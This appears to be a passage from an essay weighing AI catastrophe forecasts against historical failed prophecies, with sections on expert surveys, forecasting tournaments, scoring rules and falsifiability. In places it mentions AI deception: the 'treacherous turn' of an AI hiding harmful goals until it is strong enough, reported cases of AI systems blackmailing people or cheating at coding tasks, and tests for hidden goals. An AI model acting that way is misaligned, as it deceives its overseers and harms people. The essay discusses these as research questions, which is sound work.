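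AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the sample. But the matching median weakens the appeal to expertise, since it means that people who had barely considered the subject gave much the same answer as everyone else.

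A low threshold for catastrophe can also make experts sound more alarmed than they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody did anything new about them. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, though humanity has recovered from much larger losses.

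### The employees' letter and a prominent dissenter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

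Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the signatories of an open letter wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. Someone can want brakes on a car without expecting a crash, so we cannot tell from a signature how likely the signatory thinks a disaster is. We also don't know how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign. The letter is better evidence about the speed of AI progress, because its opening, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

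Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the reasons he gave on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

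Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. They found that the two agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

LeCun's prediction about breakthroughs matters for lock-in because a group without a lasting advantage would struggle to control the future. But whether discoveries spread depends on computer science as well as trade secrets, export controls and espionage. His skill at designing neural networks gives him no special authority on the last three, and the same is true of Hinton when he predicts extinction.

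AI researchers know most about whether AI can take over their work and how much faster AI would then improve. Historians and political scientists know more about why governments fall, but none of them has studied a government that could copy its officials exactly, so there may be no experts on whether such a government would be permanent.

### A contest between specialists and forecasters

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. A 2022 tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, tested how much that matters by bringing together superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war. The 169 participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and could revise them. The organisers paid bonuses for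 giving persuasive reasons and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. They needed this second measure because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but it rewards only knowledge of other people's opinions.

The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a fall below 5,000 people, so these figures exclude a future in which billions live under a permanent regime.

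Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants could earn money by persuading others.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened in AI, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

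| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

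Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than specialists. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios of the specialists' probability to the superforecasters' for each one would give a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress, which is strong evidence. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may provide little more evidence than one outcome, which would give a factor of between 2 and 4.

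An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI researchers and superforecasters both expected too little progress at first. The AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

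Specialists may expect too much progress in their own fields. In the tournament, they were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

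The specialists' better forecasts of test scores are a reason to trust them about how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to accept the 3% estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and the risks they expected by 2100.

Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when a wrong answer is unlikely to embarrass them. This could explain the pattern, but so could a sincere belief in an intelligence explosion. Someone who expects ordinary progress and then a sudden acceleration should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones after that.

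Worry about AI does not seem to make people worse at short-term forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of the group gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as extinction, and the group's median forecasts for 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly right.

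The size of the long-term estimates is less reliable than the order of the two groups. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. Specialists and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect. Experts also disagree too much for anyone to settle the question by deferring to them. In a follow-up with 22 participants, worried specialists gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave it 0.12%.

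### Napier's sums and Ehrlich's famine

Experts have also made or endorsed predictions that failed. In 1593 John Napier, the Scottish mathematician who later invented logarithms, published *A Plaine Discovery of the Whole Revelation of Saint John*, which set out his interpretation as numbered propositions with proofs. He took each of the seven trumpets in the Book of Revelation to stand for 245 years and calculated that the last had begun in 1541. By combining this with other numbers in the Bible, he placed the Last Judgement between 1688 and 1700.

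Napier was one of the best mathematicians in Europe and well qualified to do the arithmetic, but his mathematical expertise did not extend to the claim that a trumpet stood for 245 years. He had also studied theology seriously, but even an expert theologian could only have told him how other Christians read the passage, not whether it contained a timetable of history. His mathematical skill made the prediction look more reliable without supporting his interpretation of the trumpet, which was the step most likely to be wrong.

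Ehrlich's case is closer to AI. He was a biologist who studied butterfly populations, so he had good reason to know what happens when animals outgrow their food supply. But his forecast of mass famine also required him to predict how much grain farmers could grow, what governments would do in a shortage and how many children people would choose to have. Those were questions for agronomists, economists and demographers. While he was writing, plant breeders led by Norman Borlaug were introducing wheat varieties that greatly increased harvests in India and Pakistan.

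But not all the experts in food production were complacent. When Borlaug accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he warned that the new crops had given humanity only a breathing space and that population growth still had to slow. Ehrlich later became one of the chief organisers of the campaign to publicise nuclear winter, according to Palladium. That subject was even further from his expertise in butterflies.

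AI researchers are better placed than Napier was, because their expertise covers something the prediction depends on. They resemble Ehrlich when they go beyond what the technology can do and predict how governments, armies and ordinary people will respond. Popular accounts often use a scientist's prestige to support the whole argument, so readers can easily miss where the scientist's expertise ends.

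Expert endorsement does not make AI warnings different in kind from every failed prophecy, because Ehrlich was a scientist and had scientific support. The AI warnings differ from his in degree, since AI researchers' knowledge covers more of their argument than Ehrlich's covered of his.

### What revelation does in an argument

Napier's readers could question his interpretation of the trumpets or look for mistakes in his sums. But as believers, they could not treat any observation as evidence against the Bible itself. Arguments from revelation therefore rest on a premise that believers cannot let any observation overturn.

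A person who is certain of a premise gives it odds of 1 to 0. Multiplying those odds by any Bayes factor above zero leaves them unchanged. The factor is zero only for evidence that would be impossible if the premise were true, and the believer will not accept that any evidence is of that kind. If the prediction fails, believers have to blame something other than the premise, as Miller's followers blamed their reading of scripture.

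A revealed premise could be true, but if it were false, nobody would find out. Followers of different religions have also been certain of revelations that contradict each other, so such certainty must often be mistaken.

The main arguments about AI do not appeal to revelation, but some of their premises are hard to test. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, and then act on those goals once it was strong enough. If so, people could not tell from good behavior alone whether a system was safe.

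This reasoning can be sound, but it can also protect a belief from all evidence. Someone who becomes more worried whenever an AI system misbehaves should, to be consistent, become at least slightly less worried when it has the chance to misbehave and doesn't. They can fairly call good behaviour weak evidence. But if they count misbehaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of deception, they are treating the premise like scripture, because no behaviour could change their mind.

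Researchers can also test the idea by training weaker models to hide a goal and trying to detect it, or by studying what happens inside a model as well as what it does. A person who says beforehand which results would reduce their worry is not relying on revelation.

Yampolskiy's argument is hard to refute for a different reason. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he compares controlling superintelligence for ever to building a perpetual motion machine, because control would require extremely complex software to run without bugs for a century or more. He denies only that anyone can guarantee safety permanently, so any number of safe years would be compatible with his argument. But this also makes his conclusion modest, since engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will stand for ever either, yet they build bridges that are very unlikely to fall.

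People can also protect a premise from criticism by never stating it. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyse interviews with both optimists and pessimists, and found that 76% of the conclusions about AI's effects depended on at least one unstated premise. An unstated premise differs from one based on revelation because a critic who notices it can ask for evidence.

Most AI arguments, unlike Napier's and Miller's, don't rely on revelation. This makes them more likely to be right, because evidence can correct them. But failed secular prophecies such as Ehrlich's didn't rely on revelation either, so this is not a difference in kind.

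### Founding texts and respected leaders

Some critics reply that communities worried about AI have authorities of their own. On LessWrong, members have long urged newcomers to read the Sequences, a large collection of essays that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2006 and 2009. His ban on discussing Roko's basilisk also looks more like the act of a religious leader than that of a scientist.

Recommending a founder's work is common in secular fields too. Economists, for example, still tell students to read Keynes. A better test is how people respond when someone says the founder was wrong. When taw attacked belief in the singularity on LessWrong itself, Yudkowsky answered with arguments. Ord, whose book is among the most influential texts on existential risk, now says an intelligence explosion is unlikely, and MacAskill has publicly changed his mind about the hinge of history. People who treated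 these books as scripture would find such changes hard to explain.

Deference can also mislead people in less extreme cases. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers. The briefing material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%.

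The experts may still be right, and they may have gone to the meetings because they were already worried. But if many of them took their starting figure from the same few writers, a hundred of their judgements provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones would.

The sceptics may not have been independent either. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasting among themselves, and a shared habit of expecting little change could have lowered all their estimates.

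### Money and careers

Many people who make public claims about AI stand to gain if others believe them. Executives who warn that their product could decide the fate of humanity also make it sound worth investing in, and their employees often own shares. Researchers who study catastrophic risks need donors and governments to take those risks seriously. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave the interview about catastrophic risks, so he had reasons to reassure people.

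AI Impacts argues that it had little incentive to shape its survey's results to please funders, because money for this kind of work was easy to find and much of it went to the respondents. This answers the suspicion of donor influence, but it doesn't address the more ordinary possibility that people who choose such work are already convinced of the danger.

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology. Their own sample came mostly from universities. They are scholars who study public involvement in science, and they recommend more public dialogue about AI. Their profession would welcome that sort of conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong.

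RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* provides a rough check on whether employment shapes opinion. It reports that about 3% of researchers put existential risk first in both universities and industry. But people in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their greatest concern. Their jobs may have influenced some of their views without making them more or less afraid of extinction.

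Testimony is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to offer it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. The employees' letter is a weaker example. A slowdown could reduce the value of the signatories' shares, but they asked for an international effort, which could also restrain their competitors. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing it probably carried little risk at those companies.

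An expert's interests matter less when other people can check the evidence. An employee of an AI company can publish a correct measurement that a professor with no shares in the company misreads. Interests matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. METR doesn't sell AI models, which makes its conclusion more credible than Anthropic's own, but anyone who depends on a company for access to data has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

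## Dated prophecies and probabilistic timelines

Miller's followers settled on a day, and when it passed everyone could see that they had been wrong. Most people who warn about AI either publish a range of probabilities or decline to give dates, and defenders say this distinguishes them from the failed prophets. But the two practices differ, because the passing of time can count against someone who published probabilities but not against someone who never gave a date.

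### Mode and median

A forecaster who publishes a probabilistic timeline divides the probability among the years in which something might arrive and the possibility that it never will. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which arrival becomes as likely as not. In AI forecasts, the mode usually comes before the median, because AI's arrival can't be earlier than the present but could be delayed for centuries.

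In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, gave 2028 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. He put the chance of it arriving by then at 27%. His median was 2030, and he gave more than a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. People who remember only the 2028 date will miss that he thought such AI probably wouldn't arrive by then.

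Medians can mislead too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the experts gave that date assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

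The survey did at least define AGI, as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was when most members of the panel would agree that such a system existed, which made the panel the judge.

The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this was the only one of the nine predictions with no definition. Benaich grades his old predictions, and marked the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But he will struggle to grade this one, because a prediction that doesn't define its event is as hard to refute as one that gives no date.

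### How to grade a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a well-defined kind of AI will exist by the end of 2027. Neither result would prove the forecaster wrong, but a scoring rule can still penalize the forecast. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the AI exists by then and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

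| Probability given | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Both rules reward honest forecasts. Someone who thinks an event is 40% likely can expect the lowest penalty by saying 40%. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, instead of the square of that gap, the same person would do best to say 0%.

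In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) tested several scoring rules on 10,000 simulated products that eventually fail. The best-informed honest forecaster won under the logarithmic score, but a forecaster with the same information who habitually predicted failure too early won under an unsound rule.

Most of the dates AI forecasters have given are still ahead, so their forecasts can be graded only on what they predicted for the period that has passed. Flood forecasters have the same difficulty when a forecast covers seven days and the river doesn't flood. If someone gave a 30% chance of arrival within five years and nothing arrives, the grade depends on the 30% and not on how they spread the other 70% over later years. Taggart and two colleagues at Australia's weather bureau prove that a median can be graded in this way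 but an average cannot. An average date would be a poor summary for AI anyway, since even a small chance of "never" makes it infinite.

### A date that stays ten years away

A forecaster can consistently say that a breakthrough is ten years away and say the same a decade later, though people often laugh at such forecasts. If the breakthrough has about a 6.7% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is ten years, and it stays ten years however long the breakthrough has failed to arrive. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has not yet decayed is no more likely to decay tomorrow than it was on the first day.

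Evidence can still count against a consistent forecaster. The ten-year forecaster gave a 50% chance to ten years without the event and a 25% chance to twenty. A rival with a median of fifty years, or a yearly chance of about 1.4%, gave twenty years without the event a 76% chance. If those twenty years do pass without it, the Bayes factor is 76 divided by 25, or about three to one in the rival's favour. The ten-year forecaster's logarithmic score is then 1.39 and the rival's is 0.28, and the difference is the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor.

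A three-to-one ratio is mild evidence. Someone who had thought the first forecaster twice as likely as the rival to be right would now lean slightly towards the rival.

A prophet who puts 95% on a single year gives only a 5% chance that the year will pass without the event. Someone who saw nothing special about that year would have put that chance at nearly 100%, so a miss counts about twenty to one against the prophet. The ten-year forecaster would have to wait about 54 years without the event to do as badly against the fifty-year rival.

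But the prophet also had more to gain. If the event comes in the third year, as the prophet predicted, the Bayes factor for the prophet's forecast over the fifty-year rival is about 71, compared with about 4 for the ten-year forecaster's. Spreading a forecast over many years reduces both the credit for being right and the loss from being wrong. If someone gives no dates, a year without the event has a Bayes factor of 1 and leaves their credibility unchanged. Avoiding a date therefore makes a claim harder to refute without making it more credible. An undated claim is more probable than the same claim with a date, but only because it is less specific.

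Repeated postponements count against a forecaster sooner when the predicted dates are near. In most years from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. Someone who gave this a 50% chance every time would have put the chance of ten failures in a row at 1 in 1,024.

The ten-year forecaster also has to be sure of the yearly chance, and hardly anyone could be. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* describes a hypothetical person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much work and computing power went into it. As Epoch AI explains, the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and uses a general form of Laplace's rule to revise the estimate after each failure. In the simplest form of the rule, seventy years without success leave a 1 in 72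 chance for the next year and a median wait of 71 years. Each further year without success makes the median wait a year longer, which moves the median to a date two years later.

People who are unsure of the rate should therefore think AGI less likely to arrive soon the longer it takes, if the time elapsed is their only evidence. Most forecasters have much more evidence than that. A year without AGI can still bring a great deal of progress towards it, as 2026 did.

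### Why a probability should not drift

Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, and is sure they will say 60% next year, should say 60% now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher than today's probability, they would already be expecting evidence in favour and failing to count it.

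Rises and falls in a forecast need not be equally common. At the end of 2026, the ten-year forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2040 a 62.1% chance. If 2027 passes without arrival, which the forecaster considered 93% likely, the figure falls to 59.4%. The other 7% is the chance of arrival in 2027, which would raise the figure to 100%. The average of the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is still 62.1%. So a forecaster who lowers the figure for 2040 a little every year may be doing nothing wrong. Keeping it at 62% through several years without arrival would need a justification, such as faster progress than expected.

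Published AI forecasts have mostly moved to earlier dates instead. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later and in 2033 the year after that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and treats their agreement as strengthening the evidence. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it would be if the three methods were independent, because everyone was watching the same chatbots improve.

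Forecasters who keep moving their dates in the same direction may be responding reasonably to a series of surprises, or they may be reacting too little to each one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives evidence for the second explanation. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, had forecast that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. Anyone who noticed this pattern in 2025 and expected it to continue should have changed their dates at once instead of waiting for the next surprise.

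AI forecasts differ from the usual failed prophecy because their predicted dates keep moving nearer, whereas believers in failed prophecies had to keep postponing the date. But these repeated revisions also mean that the forecasts keep being wrong, and people can overreact to past underestimates.

### Of that day and hour

Refusing to give a date is an old religious practice. In Matthew 24:36, Jesus says that "of that day and hour knoweth no man". Augustine, in *The City of God*, rebuked Christians who calculated that the end would come 400, 500 or 1,000 years after Christ's ascension. The Quran says that only God knows when the Hour will come. Date-setters like Miller are famous partly because naming a date allowed them to fail so publicly, and many believers thought them presumptuous even before they failed.

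The chapter in Matthew also sets a rough time limit. Two verses earlier, Jesus says that "this generation shall not pass" until everything has been fulfilled, and Christians have argued ever since about what "generation" means. Believers could therefore feel that the end was close without committing to a year.

Secular writers can do the same. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor applies the verse to the careful intellectuals behind modern predictions of doom. He writes that because they speak only of possible scenarios, they are "never publicly proven wrong" when the disaster fails to arrive.

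The charge is fair against anyone who says only that AI could kill everyone within a decade, since that claim is compatible with any outcome, but it is unfair to people who publish numerical forecasts. In August 2026, the group behind *AI 2027* released an updated model of AI progress. By November, METR's findings at Anthropic had led the group to conclude that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. The result would favor a rival forecast of 20% over theirs by at least five to one. However, the 1.7 figure is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

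Lifland and colleagues' new forecast can be checked in about a year. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Compared with a sceptic who gives it 5%, the Bayes factor will favour their forecast by between 7 and 13 to 1 if such AI arrives, and the sceptic's by between 1.5 and 2.7 to 1 if it doesn't. Their group, the AI Futures Project, said in August that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is reasonable, but if such AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, people will argue about whether companies slowed down enough to excuse the miss.

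Giving probabilities is a weaker defence against Landau-Taylor's charge when the forecast is very broad. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. If it doesn't arrive in those thirteen years, the result will barely count against the experts, because they gave it an 80% chance. Such a broad forecast may be honest, but we will learn little from it about their judgement before the middle of the century.

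### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the result of building superintelligence, so they give no dates to check. Their 2025 book compares this to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water. Nobody can calculate the path of each molecule, but almost every path ends with the ice melted. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they describe good forecasting as finding the parts of the future that become "easy calls when viewed from the right angle". Quirk likes the approach but objects that a comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, which the argument about AI does not justify.

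Predicting an outcome without its timing is often sensible. A doctor can be sure that a healthy thirty-year-old will eventually die without knowing when. That certainty rests on billions of earlier deaths, just as we can predict that ice will melt because we have watched it happen. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so confidence about what one would do has to come from the theory that almost all paths lead to the same outcome, and that theory needs evidence of its own.

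Szilard, whom Yudkowsky and Soares take as their model, had a theory he could test. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element would sustain one. He tried several over the following years without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that it could give up the secret patent he had assigned to it. Then he heard that uranium atoms could be split. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn tested whether splitting uranium released the spare neutrons that a chain reaction would need. Szilard knew that finding none would make him less worried, but the experiment showed that uranium did release them.

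Critics say that the case against AI has no such test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that nobody can be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they object that a theory that predicts how future systems will behave, and nothing about earlier ones, is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, and later maintained that their theory had always allowed for both. The three critics founded a company that aims to automate work, so they would gain if people stopped worrying.

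The essay by Barnett and colleagues calls the theory untestable, but it also argues that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill people, and that people rarely catch them doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has started to fail. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems blackmailing people or cheating at coding tasks as what they would expect if training produced alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Both sides are explaining the same behaviour after the event, so it does little to show which is right unless one of them said beforehand that it was unlikely.

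Yudkowsky and Soares can make their argument without a date, but the claim that this era is pivotal needs at least a rough one. MIRI gives a rough window, saying it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. If "moderately surprised" means MIRI gives that outcome a 20% chance, twenty years without such AI would be up to five times as likely under a rival forecast as under MIRI's.

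### Predictions that would make the claim testable

A useful intermediate question is one that believers and sceptics would answer differently. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 such questions about extinction by 2100. They measured how much each answer should be expected to change a person's mind. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will catch a leading model hiding a harmful goal by 2028. If a discovery would raise their estimate to 30% and its absence would lower it to 5%, the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must still be 10%, but the person will learn a lot either way.

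Some questions that look relevant would teach us little. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than AI specialists were. But when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, experts said 62% and superforecasters said 70%. Such an event would hardly show which group was right about extinction, since both expect it.

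Forecasts about AI capabilities can be checked quickly. In the spring of 2026, the median expert forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long 80% of the time. Before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two results that should lead sceptics to give up the assumptions behind long timelines: AI finishing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

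The claim about this era also needs tests for its later steps. People on both sides could now put probabilities on the following results, which would bear on those steps.

| Step | Would favour the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research feeds on itself | Each doubling of capability up to 2030 takes less time than the last | The pace levels off although AI does most of the research |
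| Training produces goals nobody intended | Researchers find hidden goals more often in more capable models | They find fewer over several generations, with methods that reliably detect goals planted as a test |
| One group could gain control | The leading developer's advantage over its rivals grows | Rivals match each breakthrough within months, as LeCun expects |
| Control could last | AI systems told to preserve a set of rules still enforce them after many rounds of retraining | The rules drift, or people keep finding ways to change them |

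The last row is the weakest test, because a few years of faithful copying would be only weak evidence about centuries. Failure would be more informative, because if AI systems could not preserve a rulebook through ten rounds of retraining, it would be hard to believe that a regime could rely on them to preserve one forever.

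## What happened after predictions failed

Critics of AI forecasts often say that failed prophets never admit a mistake, but make an excuse, set another date and believe more firmly than before. They think AI forecasters who keep revising their timelines are doing the same. Defenders reply that changing a forecast when the evidence changes is the opposite of what prophets do. Both sides assume that believers usually become more committed after a prediction fails, an idea that comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a flying saucer group.

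### The Great Disappointment

Miller was a farmer and Baptist preacher from upstate New York. He based his calculation on Daniel 8:14, which says the sanctuary will "be cleansed" after 2,300 days. He took each day to stand for a year and the cleansing to mean the purification of the earth at Christ's return. He counted from 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes issued a decree about restoring Jerusalem. Subtracting 457 from 2,300 gave him 1843.

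Miller allowed for the Jewish calendar and expected Christ to return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period ended, he admitted his error in writing but said he still believed the day was near. Some of his followers had meanwhile noticed that there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so the 2,300 years ended in 1844. That summer the preacher Samuel Snow argued that Christ would come on the Day of Atonement, when the high priest used to cleanse the sanctuary, and dated it to 22 October. Miller accepted the new date only about two weeks beforehand.

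After what historians call the Great Disappointment, many followers gave up or went back to their old churches. Miller and his closest allies conceded that the date had been wrong but still expected Christ to return soon. A much smaller group kept the date but reinterpreted the event, saying that on 22 October Christ had entered the inner room of a sanctuary in heaven to begin the last stage of his work. This group became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which had about 3,500 members when it organised in 1863 and now has more than twenty million.

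Allowing for the missing year was an ordinary correction that anyone could check. Moving the event to heaven made further tests of the calculation impossible, because nobody on earth could see whether the event had happened.

### A flood that did not come

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued that deeply committed believers who have each other's support will respond to a failed prediction by trying harder to convert people. Winning converts would relieve cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding a belief that events had contradicted. The book gave the Millerites as a historical example.

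The main evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* came from a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and said that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Psychologists and paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. When no saucer came, Martin wrote down a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the newspapers themselves. According to the book, the failure of the prophecy made them eager to spread their beliefs.

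In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly drew on Festinger's papers, including a newly unsealed box, and concluded that the book's central claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent out a letter about the prophecy in August. According to the book, nobody published it, but a UFO magazine printed it in September. In their private notes, the researchers described members working hard to convince five visiting boys that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved.

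The book also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book placed this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the first saucer had failed to appear, Martin spent an hour and a half talking to an air force sergeant, and the book presented this as recruiting.

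Kelly found little sign of lasting belief afterwards. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership or recruitment, and the group soon broke up. The book blamed the breakup on the group's legal troubles, including the threat that Martin would be sent to a mental hospital. But Martin later attracted new followers under another name, and they compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it.

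The researchers had also interfered much more than they admitted. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night of the failure he mocked her first explanation, went outside, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message about the reprieve. Another observer faked messages from space and told a psychologist who was checking on the welfare of Laughead's children to stop investigating. Since this interference mostly encouraged belief, the group's collapse is even harder for the theory to explain.

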